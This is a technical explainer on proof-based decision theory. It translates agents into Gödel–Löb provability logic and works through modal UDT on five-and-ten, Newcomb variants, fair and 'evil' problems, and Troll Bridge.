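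Step 2 requires a provable payoff for every act. A reader suggested counting the payoff as zero when none can be proved, but Slepnev was reluctant to call the resulting choice optimal. In games between different players, some acts often have no provable payoff, and he had no good solution for those games.

The rule is hard to adapt to an agent that uses probabilities. The natural counterpart is to take any act with probability zero, but Benson-Tilsen warns that in one such framework this may only make the probability infinitesimal. Rewarding the agent for accurate beliefs doesn't help either, as a reply to Slepnev's 2010 post shows. Suppose act 1 pays 1,000 and act 2 pays 5, and the agent assigns 99% probability to both "act 1 implies a payoff of 1" and "act 2 implies a payoff of 5". It then takes act 2, and both statements are true.

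Some misleading theorems do not come from a proof that the agent avoids an act. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a world in which act 2 pays 5, while act 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent takes act 1 only if PA proves that act 1 pays 10. PA is consistent, so intuitively act 1 would pay 10. But PA can reason as follows:

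1. Suppose the agent takes act 1. Then PA proves that act 1 pays 10.
2. PA can check that proof, so it also proves that the agent takes act 1, and therefore that the payoff is 10.
3. The payoff is 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, PA is then inconsistent, and act 1 pays 0.

PA therefore proves that act 1 yields 0, and the agent takes the 5. The proof is short, so a preference for short proofs would not rule it out. It also does not start from a proof that the agent avoids act 1, because PA cannot prove that about this agent. Some researchers have changed the logic instead of the agent. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid Löb's theorem.

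## Translating the program into provability logic

Nobody can run an agent that relies on a halting oracle, and no program can decide whether PA proves an arbitrary sentence of arithmetic. But many decision problems need only statements about which act the agent takes, which payoff the world returns, and what PA can prove about the two. Provability logic covers exactly this part of arithmetic, and a computer can settle every question in it. In *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, Slepnev gives this decidability as the advantage of provability logic over agents written as programs, whose behaviour is undecidable in general.

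### The language and its rules

Provability logic, called GL after Gödel and Löb, adds the symbol □ to ordinary propositional logic. As before, □φ means that PA proves φ. The other symbols are ¬ (not), ∧ (and), → (implies), ↔ (if and only if), ⊤ (a statement that is always true) and ⊥ (a contradiction). So □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent, and ¬□⊥ means that it is consistent.

GL adds two axioms to the laws of propositional logic:

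- □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). If PA proves an implication and its first half, it proves the second half.
- □(□φ → φ) → □φ. This is Löb's theorem, written as a statement inside PA.

There is also a rule that if GL proves φ, it proves □φ. By Löb's theorem, □φ → φ cannot be an axiom.

Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that these rules are complete. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains, GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every arithmetical sentence of that form. *A primer on provability logic* therefore advises readers not to memorise the axioms. To show that GL proves a formula, one can argue that PA proves every sentence of that form.

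### Formulas that refer to themselves

An agent that reasons about its own act produces an equation p ↔ φ(p), with the same letter on both sides. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in 1975 that if every p in φ(p) is inside a □, the equation has a solution, meaning a formula B that does not contain p and for which GL proves B ↔ φ(B). The solution is unique up to provable equivalence in GL.

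For example, p ↔ ¬□p describes a sentence that is true exactly when PA cannot prove it. Its solution is ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. The equation p ↔ □p has the solution ⊤, by Löb's theorem. The result fails without the boxes, because p ↔ ¬p has no solution and every statement solves p ↔ p.

### Evaluating a formula on a chain of worlds

A modeller can evaluate these formulas without searching for proofs, by working out whether each one is true at each "world" in a chain numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The connectives behave as usual, and □φ is true at a world if φ is true at all lower worlds. World 0 has no lower worlds, so every boxed formula is true there, even □⊥.

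| Formula | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | True | False | False | False |
| ¬□⊥ | False | True | True | True |
| □□⊥ | True | True | False | False |
| □¬□⊥ | True | False | False | False |

PA proves a formula that contains no letters if the table shows it as true at every world, and the formula is actually true if its final, stable value is "true". The formula in the second row, which states that PA is consistent, is actually true but fails at world 0, so PA does not prove it.

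The low-numbered worlds represent situations that PA cannot rule out. At world 0, PA is inconsistent. At world 1, PA is consistent, but adding the axiom that it is consistent makes it inconsistent. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) use the same method in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* to work out how programs that reason about each other will behave. LaVictoire's summary post of the same title explains that they read off the result where PA is consistent, PA with that axiom is consistent, and so on up. This is why the final value counts as the truth.

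A formula always has a final value. Once φ fails at some world, □φ is false at all later worlds, so □φ can change only once, from true to false. A formula contains finitely many boxes, so its value eventually stops changing. When filling in a table, the modeller can stop as soon as a new row makes no further boxed formula false, because every later row will be the same.

Formulas that contain undetermined letters need branching trees of worlds instead of a single chain. Deciding whether GL proves such a formula is PSPACE-complete, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The memory needed grows only polynomially with the formula's length, but the time may grow much faster. Small problems are still easy, and *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) describes a Haskell program that efficiently computes what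 two such agents do against each other. *Mechanising Gödel–Löb Provability Logic in HOL Light* (Maggesi and Perini Brogi, 2023) presents a prototype theorem prover for GL built inside a proof assistant.

### A first agent

Slepnev's slides begin with the question "Would you like some chocolate?" Let A mean that the agent says yes and U that it gets chocolate. The agent says yes if and only if PA proves that saying yes leads to chocolate:

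A ↔ □(A → U).

Suppose first that the agent gets the chocolate exactly when it says yes, so U ↔ A. At world 0 the boxed formula is true, so the agent says yes and gets the chocolate. The implication A → U therefore holds at world 0, so the agent also says yes at world 1. The same happens at every later world, so the agent says yes.

Suppose that the agent gets chocolate only by saying no, so U ↔ ¬A. At world 0 it again says yes, but gets nothing. A → U is then false at world 0, so from world 1 onwards the agent says no and gets chocolate. The solution is A = □⊥, and □⊥ is false because PA is consistent.

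The agent's formula is the same in both cases, and it finds the act that leads to chocolate. *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (Slepnev, posting as cousin_it, 2017) calls this dependence of outcome on act "logical causality", since no physical cause is involved. Abram Demski objects in a comment that the name is too broad, because it suggests an account of any mathematical "what if", such as what would follow if π were 3, but the method covers only the agent's own acts.

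### Universes, agents, problems and theories

To handle more acts and outcomes, the modeller needs one formula for each:

- A *modal universe* is a list of formulas U₁, …, Uₙ, where Uⱼ means that outcome j occurs. The outcomes run from best to worst, and GL must prove that exactly one of the formulas is true.
- A *modal agent* is a list A₁, …, Aₘ, where Aᵢ means that the agent takes act i. Again, GL must prove that exactly one is true.
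- A *decision problem* is a universe with blanks for the agent's acts. It gives the outcomes as formulas P₁(a₁, …, aₘ), …, Pₙ(a₁, …, aₘ).
- A *decision theory* is an agent with blanks for the outcomes. It gives the acts as formulas T₁(u₁, …, uₙ), …, Tₘ(u₁, …, uₙ), in which every blank is inside a □.

Benja Fallenstein proposed this treatment of problems and theories in a comment on Slepnev's post. The agent's acts may appear outside boxes in the problem, but the outcomes may appear only inside boxes in the theory. This matches the programs in the previous section, where the world calls the agent but the agent can only prove things about the world.

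To translate a world program, the modeller replaces each call to the agent with the letter for its act and each unlimited proof search with □. PA must be able to prove from the source code that the program returns payoff j exactly when formula Pⱼ is true. If the translation is wrong, the calculation that follows will be about a different problem.

Every pairing of a theory with a problem has exactly one result. Substituting the problem's formulas into the theory puts every mention of the agent's acts inside a box, so the fixed-point theorem applies. The chain of worlds shows this more directly. At each world, the agent's act depends only on what happens at lower worlds, and the outcome depends on this act and lower worlds. The modeller can therefore fill in the table one row at a time.

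Without the restriction on boxes, the conditions can contradict each other or fail to determine what the agent does. Suppose the agent gets a million if and only if it takes one box, and it follows the rule "take one box if and only if I do not get the million". If A stands for "the agent takes one box", these conditions reduce to A ↔ ¬A, which is impossible. If the rule is instead "take one box if and only if I get the million", they reduce to A ↔ A, which is true whether or not the agent takes one box.

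### Modal UDT

Slepnev's modal version of updateless decision theory, or modal UDT, looks for the best outcome that PA proves to follow from one of the agent's acts:

```
for each outcome, from best to worst:
    for each act, in a fixed order:
        if PA proves "I take this act → this outcome occurs":
            take this act and stop
take the default act
```

The agent takes act i if, for some outcome j, □(Aᵢ → Uⱼ) is true and the corresponding formula is false for every act-outcome pair earlier in the search. It also takes the default act if all these formulas are false.

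On the chain, it is easy to check what PA proves about an act. At a given world, □(Aᵢ → Uⱼ) is true if act i led to outcome j at every lower world where the agent took it. If the agent has not taken act i at any lower world, the formula is true for every outcome j, including the best one. The agent will therefore try act i, unless the formula for the best outcome is also true of an act that comes earlier in its order. This has the same effect as the chicken rule, without a separate instruction.

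In the five-and-ten problem, for example, suppose the agent considers the $5 bill first. At world 0, PA "proves" that taking the $5 bill yields $10, so the agent takes it. At world 1 that claim has failed, because taking the $5 bill yielded only $5 at world 0. The agent has not yet taken the $10 bill, so nothing contradicts the claim that taking it yields $10, and the agent takes it. This confirms the claim, so the agent takes the $10 bill at every later world.

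Fallenstein points out that some spurious claims can still be provable. If the agent considers the $10 bill first, it takes $10 at every world, so PA proves that it never takes $5, and therefore that taking $5 yields $10. This does no harm, because the agent already gets the best outcome on its list.

### Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent

Let A mean that the agent takes one box, so that ¬A means it takes both, and let P mean that the predictor fills the opaque box. The four outcomes, from best to worst, are:

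| Payoff | Formula |
|---|---|
| $1,001,000 | ¬A ∧ P |
| $1,000,000 | A ∧ P |
| $1,000 | ¬A ∧ ¬P |
| $0 | A ∧ ¬P |

The modeller still has to specify when the predictor fills the box. If the predictor runs the agent's program and fills the box exactly when the program one-boxes, then P ↔ A. Slepnev uses this equation, which makes the first and last outcomes impossible. They stay on the list because the agent has to discover for itself that they are impossible.

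Suppose the agent considers one-boxing before two-boxing. For each world, the third column below gives the first claim in the agent's search that is true at that world.

| World | Act | Claim the agent acts on | Box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One box | One box → $1,001,000 | Full | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | Both boxes | Both boxes → $1,001,000 | Empty | $1,000 |
| 2 | One box | One box → $1,000,000 | Full | $1,000,000 |
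| 3 onwards | One box | One box → $1,000,000 | Full | $1,000,000 |

At world 0 every claim counts as provable, so the agent acts on the first one, that one-boxing yields $1,001,000. It gets only $1,000,000, so that claim is not provable at any later world. At world 1 the claim that two-boxing yields $1,001,000 still counts as provable, because the agent has not yet taken both boxes. It takes both and gets $1,000. From world 2 on, neither act provably yields $1,001,000, so the search moves to the claim that one-boxing yields $1,000,000. This claim remains provable at all later worlds, so modal UDT takes one box and gets $1,000,000. Considering two-boxing first changes what happens at the early worlds but not the result.

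The outcomes the modeller lists can affect what PA can prove about the agent. If the list contains only the two possible payoffs and the agent considers one-boxing first, the agent takes one box at every world, so PA proves that it one-boxes. If the list also includes $1,001,000, the agent takes both boxes at world 1, so PA no longer proves that it one-boxes. The payoff is the same in both cases because this predictor does not use proofs.

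### Newcomb's problem with a predictor that looks for a proof

Now suppose that the predictor fills the box if and only if PA proves that the agent will take one box. Then P ↔ □A replaces P ↔ A, and everything else stays the same, including the agent, its order of search and the list of outcomes.

| World | Act | Claim the agent acts on | Box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One box | One box → $1,001,000 | Full | $1,000,000 |
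| 1 | Both boxes | Both boxes → $1,001,000 | Full | $1,001,000 |
| 2 | Both boxes | Both boxes → $1,001,000 | Empty | $1,000 |
| 3 | One box | One box → $1,000,000 | Empty | $0 |
| 4 onwards | Default | None | Empty | $0 or $1,000 |

The box is full at world 1 because the agent took one box at world 0, the only lower world. The agent takes both boxes at world 1, so □A is false and the box is empty from world 2 onwards. At world 2 the agent still acts on the claim that two-boxing yields $1,001,000, which was true at world 1. The claim is false at world 2, so the agent takes one box at world 3 and gets nothing.

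By world 4, one-boxing has led to both $1,000,000 and $0, and two-boxing has led to both $1,001,000 and $1,000. PA therefore cannot prove that either act leads to any single outcome. The agent takes its default action and gets $0 if the default is one-boxing, or $1,000 if it is two-boxing. A simpler agent that always one-boxes (A = ⊤) gets $1,000,000, because PA proves that it will one-box.

The result is stranger if the agent considers two-boxing first. It then two-boxes at worlds 0 and 1 and one-boxes at worlds 2 and 3, and its payoffs are $1,001,000, $1,000, $0 and $0. From world 3 onwards, the only claim that PA can prove about either act is that one-boxing yields $0, so the agent one-boxes and gets nothing, whatever its default. Two-boxing would have paid $1,000, but PA cannot prove this because two-boxing paid $1,001,000 at world 0.

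A stronger proof system does not help the agent. The modeller can let the agent assume an extra axiom φ by replacing each □ψ in its search with □(φ → ψ), which means that PA with φ added proves ψ. If φ is the statement that PA is consistent, and the predictor still uses PA alone, the table gains another row at the top like the first one, and the agent that considers one-boxing first still takes its default.

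### What "predicts" can mean

In both versions one could say that the predictor "knows the agent's source code and fills the box if it predicts one-boxing". The formulas A and □A make these two different problems. A third version is possible, in which the predictor fills the box unless PA proves that the agent will take both, so that P ↔ ¬□¬A. The payoffs for modal UDT when it considers one-boxing first, and for two agents that ignore the problem entirely, are:

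| The box is full if | Modal UDT | Always one box | Always both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent takes one box (A) | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| PA proves one-boxing (□A) | $0 or $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| PA does not prove two-boxing (¬□¬A) | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

In the third version, modal UDT takes one box at world 0, where the box is empty. This single instance prevents PA from proving that the agent takes both boxes, so the box is full from world 1 onwards. The agent takes both boxes at all of those worlds, and it gets the best payoff because PA cannot prove that it does so.

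Only the first predictor is right about every agent. Assuming that PA proves only truths, the second never fills the box for an agent that takes both, but it can leave the box empty for an agent that takes one. It makes this mistake about modal UDT when the default is one-boxing. The third can fill the box for an agent that takes both. If the predictor is meant to be accurate whatever the agent does, the modeller should use A, or check that PA can prove which choice the agent makes before using a proof-based version.

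A proof-based predictor can still be the right model of someone who wants a guarantee before acting, such as a lender who refuses any borrower whose repayment is in doubt. But modal UDT's poor result with this predictor may not count against it. With a one-boxing default, modal UDT takes the same box as the agent that always one-boxes but gets $1,000,000 less, so the payoff depends on more than the act.

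### What the translation leaves out

GL has no probabilities, so a predictor that runs the agent but is right only 99% of the time has no direct translation. The modeller can instead average the payoffs beforehand, as in a world program, and list the two expected values as the outcomes. Modal UDT then takes one box. Demski suggests using expected values this way in his comments on Slepnev's post, but warns that they are often too hard to compute in complicated situations.

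A random act needs a similar device. Slepnev's example is a forgetful driver who, to get home, must continue at the first of two identical intersections and turn off at the second. He sees a coin flip at each one. The modeller writes one formula for his act on heads, another for his act on tails, and an outcome formula for each of the four possible pairs of flips. If he continues on heads and turns off on tails, he gets home in one case out of four, when the coins land heads and then tails. This policy and its reverse are the best he can do, because he never gets home if he always continues or always turns off.

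These devices cover chance events with known probabilities, but not an agent's uncertainty about mathematics, which Slepnev leaves to further work. In GL an implication is either provable or not, so the agent facing the second predictor has no basis for comparing two acts whose consequences it cannot prove. An agent with degrees of belief might still judge one act more promising than the other. Barasz and colleagues list replacing provability with probabilistic reasoning as an open problem for their own agents.

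GL also has no way to represent time limits. □ means that a proof exists, whatever its length, so GL cannot describe a predictor with less computing time than the agent. LaVictoire and colleagues defend unlimited proof search as a simplification and say that their methods have counterparts for agents with bounded proof lengths. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) develops a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited resources.

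Finally, GL has no quantifiers. A modeller can write that the agent takes one box, but not that every agent with a certain property does. *Modal combat*, an introduction to programs that play the prisoner's dilemma by reasoning about each other's code, describes this limit as what GL gives up to be decidable. Adding quantifiers would remove decidability, the main reason for the translation. V. A. Vardanyan proved in 1986 that no program can list all the valid principles of provability logic with quantifiers, which implies that no program can decide which formulas are valid.

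## Checking whether a problem is fair

A problem is *extensional*, or fair, if agents that take the same action always get the same outcome, however they decide. Newcomb's problem with a predictor that looks for a proof is unfair because two agents that both take one box can get different payoffs, so a low payoff there is weak evidence of a bad choice. Benja Fallenstein formalized this definition in 2015 and used it to work out how well a decision theory can do on fair problems.

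### The definition and a quick test

Let a and b stand for two agents, each a list of formulas for its acts, and let P(a) be the list of outcome formulas when agent a faces the problem. The problem is *provably extensional* if GL proves

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)),

where ↔ between two lists means that their formulas match one by one.

A quick test is whether the letters for the agent's acts appear only outside boxes. If they do, the problem is provably extensional, because the extensionality condition then follows from propositional logic alone. Boxes that don't mention the agent are allowed. For example, a problem that rewards act 1 if PA is consistent and act 2 otherwise passes the test, since its only boxed formula is □⊥.

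Of the three predictors in the previous section, the one that runs the agent (A) passes, and the two that look for proofs (□A and ¬□¬A) fail. Failing the test does not prove that a problem is unfair. For example, the formula a ∧ (□a ∨ ¬□a) fails because it has the agent's act inside boxes, but it is equivalent to plain a, which passes.

A problem can be unfair even though GL lets us substitute equivalent formulas for each other. If GL proves that two agents act alike, it also proves that they get the same outcome in any problem, but two agents can act alike without PA being able to prove it. For example, an agent that always one-boxes (⊤) and an agent that one-boxes exactly when PA is consistent (¬□⊥) both take one box. A predictor that looks for a proof of one-boxing fills the box for the first agent and leaves it empty for the second, because PA cannot prove its own consistency.

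### A fair problem that each theory fails

For any decision theory, the LessWrong user drnickbone described a fair problem on which that theory does worse than a simple rival. Fallenstein calls these "evil" problems and constructs them in provability logic. Let T be a theory with at least two acts and two possible outcomes:

1. Write a template with two slots, one for the agent's act and one for T's act. The outcome is the best one if the two acts differ and the second best if they match.
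2. Put T's act in both slots. T mentions outcomes only inside boxes, so the fixed-point theorem gives a unique solution B, which is what T does here.
3. Keep B in the second slot and leave the first slot open for whichever agent faces the problem.

When T faces this problem, it does B, matches itself and gets the second-best outcome. An agent that always does something other than B gets the best outcome. The problem is provably fair because the open slot is outside all boxes. The outcome doesn't depend on which theory an agent follows, so any other agent that does B also gets the second-best outcome. So no theory is best on every fair problem.

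For modal UDT with two acts, the chain of worlds looks like this:

| World | Act | Claim the agent acts on | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Act 1 → best | Second best |
| 1 | 2 | Act 2 → best | Second best |
| 2 onwards | 1 | Act 1 → second best | Second best |

Modal UDT takes act 1, so an agent that always takes act 2 gets the best outcome. Modal UDT cannot derive this from the consequences of its own acts, because the problem compares whichever act it takes with that same act.

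### The anti-Newcomb problem

Vanessa Kosoy gives a more familiar example in *Identity and quining in UDT*. The predictor ignores the player and simulates what a UDT agent would do in the player's place. The world program is Nesov's world2() with udt() in place of agent2(), so the predictor runs udt() while the actual choice comes from agent(). drnickbone had earlier posed the same problem for timeless decision theory.

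If agent() is a UDT agent, it proves that its output equals udt(), takes one box and gets $1,000,000. The box is then full for everyone, so a CDT agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. If the transparent box holds just under $1,000,000, the CDT agent gets almost twice as much as the UDT agent.

Kosoy blames the way UDT agents identify themselves. A UDT agent treats a program as itself whenever the program provably gives the same output as the agent, even if a predictor is running that program for a different purpose. She suggests that an agent should instead ask what its designer, or "precursor", would have wanted to build. The precursor knows that the predictor will simulate UDT no matter which agent the precursor builds, so it builds one that takes both boxes.

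The predictor could also simulate this improved theory. Kosoy's answer is that the improved agent should then take both boxes and accept $1,000. A commenter objected that it could have had $1,000,000 by taking one. The table shows what each choice costs:

| The simulated theory takes | Its own followers get | The best any agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

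A theory that takes both boxes is optimal in the sense that no other agent does better on the same problem, but agents that follow it get $999,000 less than they would if it took only one box. Kosoy accepts this because the precursor cannot change what the simulated theory does. The commenter thinks the agent's own choice determines what the boxes contain, so it should choose the larger sum. Anyone who calls a theory optimal on this problem has to say which standard they mean.

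### Randomising and thinking for longer

Paul Christiano suggested that an agent might escape evil problems by using randomness that the problem has no access to. This works in some versions, such as one Kosoy considers that penalises each act according to how likely the simulated theory is to choose it. If that theory chooses uniformly at random, no rival theory does better.

Another of drnickbone's problems blocks this escape. The predictor calculates how likely the theory is to pick each of ten boxes and puts a prize in the least likely one, or in the lowest-numbered of these if there is a tie. An agent that follows the theory finds the prize at most 10% of the time, because the least likely of ten boxes has a probability of at most 10%. An agent that can repeat the predictor's calculation finds it every time.

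Christiano objected that this is a computational trick. To find the prize, the rival has to work out what UDT would do and then compute a little further, so its success is not surprising. If someone told the UDT agent what the rival chose, it could make the same choice. He also wondered whether the trick needed a prize that moves to a different box after a tiny change in the probabilities.

He soon withdrew the objection because of a variant of the anti-Newcomb problem in which the predictor simulates a UDT agent that already knows that a CDT agent takes both boxes. The predictor fills the box with a probability equal to the simulated agent's probability of taking one box. Telling the real UDT agent what the CDT agent does no longer helps, because the simulated agent knows it too. The UDT agent still takes one box and gets $1,000 less than the CDT agent. This problem also has no discontinuity,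 since the chance of a full box varies smoothly with the simulated agent's probabilities.

### Adding true axioms

Christiano's objection still usefully suggests comparing a theory with its rivals after giving it enough information. Fallenstein did this by proving that, for every provably fair problem, there is a true axiom φ such that modal UDT gets the best outcome available to any agent if it searches for proofs in PA with φ added.

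In a fair problem, each act has one true outcome, the one that an agent gets by always taking that act. To begin the proof, let φ state the true outcome of every act. Let j be the best of these outcomes and i the first act in the agent's search order that leads to j.

1. PA with φ proves "I take act i → outcome j occurs". If the agent takes act i, it acts like the agent that always takes act i. By provable fairness the two get the same outcome, and φ states that this is j. The search therefore stops at this claim if it has not stopped before.
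2. The search cannot stop before this claim. If it did, the agent would act on some earlier claim, and that claim would be true because PA and φ are true. The agent would then get either an outcome better than j, which no act leads to, or outcome j from an act that comes before i, which contradicts the choice of i.

Step 1 fails for an unfair problem, because an agent that always takes act i may get a different outcome from another agent that takes act i.

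Writing every payoff into an axiom seems close to giving the agent the answer. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a stronger theorem, which Christiano suggested. If modal UDT's proof system can prove which action a rival theory takes on a provably fair problem and which outcome it gets, modal UDT does at least as well as that rival. The argument is the same, with the rival's action and outcome in place of i and j.

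This theorem also applies to the Christiano variant. The UDT agent there knows what its rival does but not what its rival gets. No true axiom could let the version of UDT that the predictor simulates prove the missing fact, because if that version could prove that two-boxing pays $1,001,000, it would take both boxes, and the box that might have held $1,000,000 would be empty. A version with stronger axioms than the simulated one can prove that two-boxing pays $1,001,000.

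Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff found that the axioms need not mention the problem. The formula ¬□ⁿ⊥, where □ⁿ⊥ is n boxes followed by ⊥, is false at worlds 0 to n − 1 and true from world n onwards. The truth value of any formula without letters eventually stops changing, so if n is large enough, ¬□ⁿ⊥ is true only at worlds where that value has settled. PA with ¬□ⁿ⊥ can then prove or refute the formula. A strong enough consistency statement therefore provides every fact about acts and outcomes that the proof needs, and any larger n also works. According to the comments on the theorem, it should also hold for the version of modal UDT with an explicit chicken rule.

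In the evil problem for modal UDT, the act B settles at world 2, so n = 2 is enough. With the axiom ¬□□⊥, the agent ignores what happened at worlds 0 and 1:

| World | Ordinary modal UDT | With ¬□□⊥ added | Outcome for the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Act 1 | Act 1 | Second best |
| 1 | Act 2 | Act 1 | Best |
| 2 | Act 1 | Act 1 | Second best |
| 3 onwards | Act 1 | Act 2 | Best |

The stronger agent has its own evil problem, which requires a larger n. So for each fair problem some n is large enough, but no single n is large enough for all of them. If modal UDT fails on a fair problem, the modeller should increase n before blaming the theory.

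### Two problems that no theory can both win

For unfair problems, stronger axioms may not help. Patrick LaVictoire, working with Herreshoff, found two very simple problems that show this. Each has two acts, *a* and *not-a*, and two outcomes, good and bad:

- In the first, the outcome is good if and only if PA proves that the agent takes *a*.
- In the second, the outcome is good if and only if PA proves that the agent takes *not-a*.

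An agent that always takes *a* wins the first problem, and one that always takes *not-a* wins the second. No modal decision theory wins both. Every boxed formula is true at world 0, and outcomes appear in a modal theory only inside boxes, so the theory's act at world 0 is the same in both problems. If that act is *a*, PA cannot prove that the agent takes *not-a*, so the agent loses the second problem. If the act is *not-a*, the agent loses the first problem for the same reason. Adding axioms to the agent's proof system does not change this, because the formulas for its proof search are still boxed and so still true at world 0.

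Modal UDT can lose the second problem even when it does what the problem seems to ask. If it considers *a* first, it takes *a* at worlds 0 and 1 and *not-a* from world 2 onwards. It actually takes *not-a*, but PA cannot prove this, so the outcome is bad.

Both problems are unfair, but a modeller may still need one like them for cases such as the cautious lender. Every modal theory loses at least one of the two, so it would be unreasonable to blame modal UDT for losing one.

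### A five-and-ten problem that only looks fair

Fallenstein also changed the five-and-ten problem so that it is fair in practice, but PA cannot prove that it is. Taking the $5 bill always pays $5. Taking the $10 bill pays $10, unless PA proves that the agent will not take it, in which case it pays nothing. If a₁ means taking the ten and a₂ taking the five, the outcomes are:

| Payoff | Formula |
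|---|---|
| $10 | a₁ ∧ ¬□¬a₁ |
| $5 | a₂ |
| $0 | a₁ ∧ □¬a₁ |

PA proves only truths, so it never proves that an agent will leave the ten if the agent in fact takes it. The third outcome therefore never happens, and every agent that takes the ten gets $10. Modal UDT still takes the five:

| World | Considers the ten first | Considers the five first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Takes the ten, gets $0 | Takes the five, gets $5 |
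| 1 | Takes the five, gets $5 | Takes the ten, gets $0 |
| 2 onwards | Takes the five, gets $5 | Takes the five, gets $5 |

In each column, the agent takes the ten at only one world, where PA "proves" that it doesn't. It takes the ten there because of modal UDT's built-in counterpart of the chicken rule. This is usually harmless, but here the payoff depends on the same "proof", so PA proves that taking the ten pays nothing. The agent therefore judges the ten by the one situation in which taking it is a mistake.

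The optimality theorem doesn't apply, because PA cannot prove that the problem is fair. Consider again the agents ⊤ and ¬□⊥, now as rules for taking the ten. At world 1 both take it, but the first gets $10 and the second gets nothing, because it left the ten at world 0. If we strengthen the agent's proof system by assuming that PA is consistent, the agent takes the ten if it considers the ten first. If it considers the five first, it still takes the five, and no axiom of the form ¬□ⁿ⊥ changes that. It takes the five at every world up to n, so when it tries the ten at world n + 1, PA again "proves" that it never does.

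### Troll Bridge

In Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge*, an agent can cross a bridge or stay. Staying is worth 0. Crossing is worth 10 if PA is consistent, but if PA is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. Apart from the payoffs, this is the earlier problem in which one act is worth 10 only if PA is consistent. The problem passes the quick test for fairness because the troll's condition, □⊥, does not mention the agent. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat.

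| World | Considers crossing first | Considers staying first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Crosses, gets −10 | Stays, gets 0 |
| 1 | Stays, gets 0 | Crosses, gets 10 |
| 2 onwards | Stays, gets 0 | Crosses, gets 10 |

The agent that considers crossing before staying crosses only at world 0, where PA is inconsistent. PA therefore proves that crossing leads to an explosion, and the agent stays. Since the problem is fair, adding the axiom that PA is consistent solves it. The agent then crosses regardless of which act it considers first.

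A reader objected that Demski's argument depends on the details of the agent's code, and the second column of results confirms this. Demski replied that the troll can change too, since it is meant to punish crossing "for a dumb reason". If the troll blows up the bridge when PA proves that the agent will not cross, the problem is Fallenstein's five-and-ten problem with payoffs of 10, 0 and −10, and modal UDT fails it in either order.

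Demski objects to a proof-based agent's certainty that the bridge would explode. He doesn't blame the agent for not crossing, because it cannot prove that the bridge is safe. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* traces this certainty to reasoning backwards from the act to the proof search that caused it. In a causal graph, an intervention on the act would block this inference by cutting the arrow from the proof search to the act, but logic has no established equivalent of cutting that arrow.

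Demski also gives a version for an agent with probabilities, whose refusal is harder to excuse. The agent crosses if it assigns crossing probability zero, which is its chicken rule, and stays if it assigns staying probability zero. Otherwise it takes the act with the higher expected utility, and it stays if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. The agent's beliefs respect proofs, and it can reason as follows:

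1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing yields −10, and that the agent crosses.
2. Because of the proof, the agent expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. It cannot have crossed for the higher expected utility, so it crossed because of the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge.
3. So if there is a proof that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof.

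The agent therefore stays, because it is certain that crossing would lead to the explosion. It would give up a possible gain of 10 even if the explosion reduced its payoff by only 0.000001. Experience may not help either. Demski reports that one kind of learning agent can cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, and then stop when it finds the proof. In that version, the troll also punishes the agent's random exploratory crossings.

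Demski compares the refusal to cross to EDT's behaviour in the smoking lesion. In both cases, the agent avoids an act because it would be evidence of an internal fault. One commenter finds the refusal sane, since an agent that crosses only if it can prove its own consistency must be inconsistent if it crosses. Demski replies by analogy that a chess player should work out where a move leads before deciding that only a mad player would make it. Otherwise, she may reject a good move merely because she expects to reject it.

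The chicken rule thus prevents one kind of spurious proof but exposes agents to another. Demski is reluctant to drop it because the kind it prevents is much more common.

### Another agent, or another output

These verdicts depend on what "could have done better" means. The optimality theorem compares modal UDT with other agents placed in the same problem. *Third-person counterfactuals* asks instead what would have happened if the same agent had given a different output. It proposes that an act *leads to* an outcome if PA proves that the act implies the outcome and does not prove that the agent avoids the act. This leaves two cases with no answer:

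- PA proves that the agent never takes the act, so every claim about what the act leads to is provable.
- PA cannot tie the act to any single outcome.

If every act leads to some outcome, the agent and problem together are "fully informative". Modal UDT then takes an act that leads to the best of these outcomes, because it searches from the best outcome down and cannot miss a provable claim.

By this standard, the evil problem is no failure. Both of modal UDT's acts lead to the second-best outcome, so a different output would not have helped. The two standards compare as follows, assuming that the agent considers act 1, *a*, the ten or crossing first:

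| Problem | Modal UDT gets | An agent that always takes the other act gets | Modal UDT's other act leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil problem | Second best | Best | Second best |
| Reward for provable *not-a* | Bad | Bad | No single outcome |
| Five-and-ten variant | $5 | $10 | $0 |
| Troll Bridge | 0 | 10 | −10 |

In the second row, an agent that always takes *not-a* does better than modal UDT, even though modal UDT takes the same act. Varying the output gives no answer there, so we can at least see that something is wrong. The last two rows are more troubling because both problems are fully informative. The definition gives a definite answer, that modal UDT is optimal, yet any agent that takes the ten gets $10 and any agent that crosses the bridge arrives safely.

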